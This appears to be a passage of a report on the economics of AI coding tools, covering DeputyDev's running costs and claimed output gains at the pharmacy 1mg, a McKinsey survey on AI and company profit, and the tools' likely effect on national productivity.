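Few studies report a gain and its running cost for the same group of people. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports both for DeputyDev, a tool that the Indian online pharmacy 1mg built for its roughly 300 engineers. DeputyDev writes code and reviews pull requests, mostly using Claude models.

The AI tool that Kumar and colleagues studied cost about $32 per engineer per month to run from April to August 2025. Their paper gives a five-month total of $46,833, but its entries add up to $47,833 because the July total is $1,000 too low. About nine-tenths of the money went on model use, and the rest on servers and databases. Kumar and colleagues say the tool adds 1–2% to engineering costs, which implies that an engineer costs the company roughly $1,600 to $3,100 a month.

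They report that the company shipped 28% more code. The 30 heaviest users shipped 61% more lines than before, while the 30 lightest shipped 11% fewer. The average time from opening a pull request to finishing it also fell from about 150 hours to 100.

The evidence that DeputyDev caused these changes is weak. Kumar and colleagues sorted engineers by how much they used the tool, and an engineer with a large project would probably have used it more and shipped more code even if it didn't help. They say they matched the two groups on past productivity, yet the light users had shipped 50% more code than the heavy users before the tool arrived. Some of the later narrowing of that gap may be ordinary fluctuation. The study has no comparison group for the faster reviews, and the company was also changing its review process at the time.

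Still, a tool this cheap needs very little benefit to pay for itself. Engineers estimated that it saved them about 20 minutes a day. For an engineer who costs $3,000 a month and works 20 days, that time would be worth about $125 a month, four times the running cost. If we instead measure the benefit by the 28% rise in code, the tool breaks even at a pass-through of just under 4%. Demirer and colleagues found a pass-through from lines of code to releases of about 3% for agents and 4% for autocomplete, although those figures probably exaggerate the loss between code and release.

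The running cost also leaves out the engineers who built DeputyDev. Four engineers working on it full time at $3,000 a month each would cost $12,000 a month, more than the roughly $9,600 a month the company spent on running it. A firm that buys a finished tool avoids this cost. But the contrast with the $856 bill is useful for employers in low-wage countries, who can still gain from AI if they keep its use cheap. DeputyDev's costs date from 2025, before developers gave agents such long jobs.

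### Company profits

If the tools are worth more than they cost, the surplus should eventually appear in company accounts. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 professionals and business leaders for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had affected their company's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Fortune describes the effect reported by the 37% as "meaningful", while Dan Tinkoff of McKinsey told ITPro that the figure covers any positive contribution.

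The survey covers every use of AI, from customer service to marketing, so it provides little evidence about coding tools. It also relies on respondents' own impressions, and some probably could not separate AI's effect on profit from other changes that year.

A real gain from coding tools could easily go unnoticed in a company's profit. Suppose a company with $40 million in operating profit employs 100 developers, and each brings the $15,200 surplus from the main case. The total is $1.5 million before overhead and rework, which is less than 4% of profit. Profit often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons. The 37% is therefore weak evidence that the tools don't pay for themselves, but it does suggest that large gains in profit are not yet common.

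Individual gains may also fail to reach the wider organization. ITPro reports that Accenture found companies are changing their processes more slowly than they are adopting AI, which fits Chen and Stratton's evidence of a queue at code review. FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that running costs are limiting AI use at some of the companies McKinsey surveyed, though most plan to invest more. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

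### Returns across the economy

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a Stanford economist's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that companies are starting to benefit from their earlier investments, the rising part of the J-curve. But a single year's growth can have many causes, and the claim is about the whole economy, not software specifically.

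AI spending also raises costs for buyers outside the industry. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025. It says demand from AI has been pushing up prices for two years and is now raising them for consumer electronics. Much of what those buyers lose goes to chip makers, so this is more a transfer than a loss to society. But other buyers' losses don't appear in the accounts of a firm deciding whether to buy coding tools.

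The gain from coding tools would be hard to detect in national statistics even if every firm did as well as the one in the main case, where finished output rises by about 14% (0.31 × 46%). Assuming developers account for 2% of the economy's output, that would add less than 0.3% to the total, spread over the years firms took to adopt the tools.
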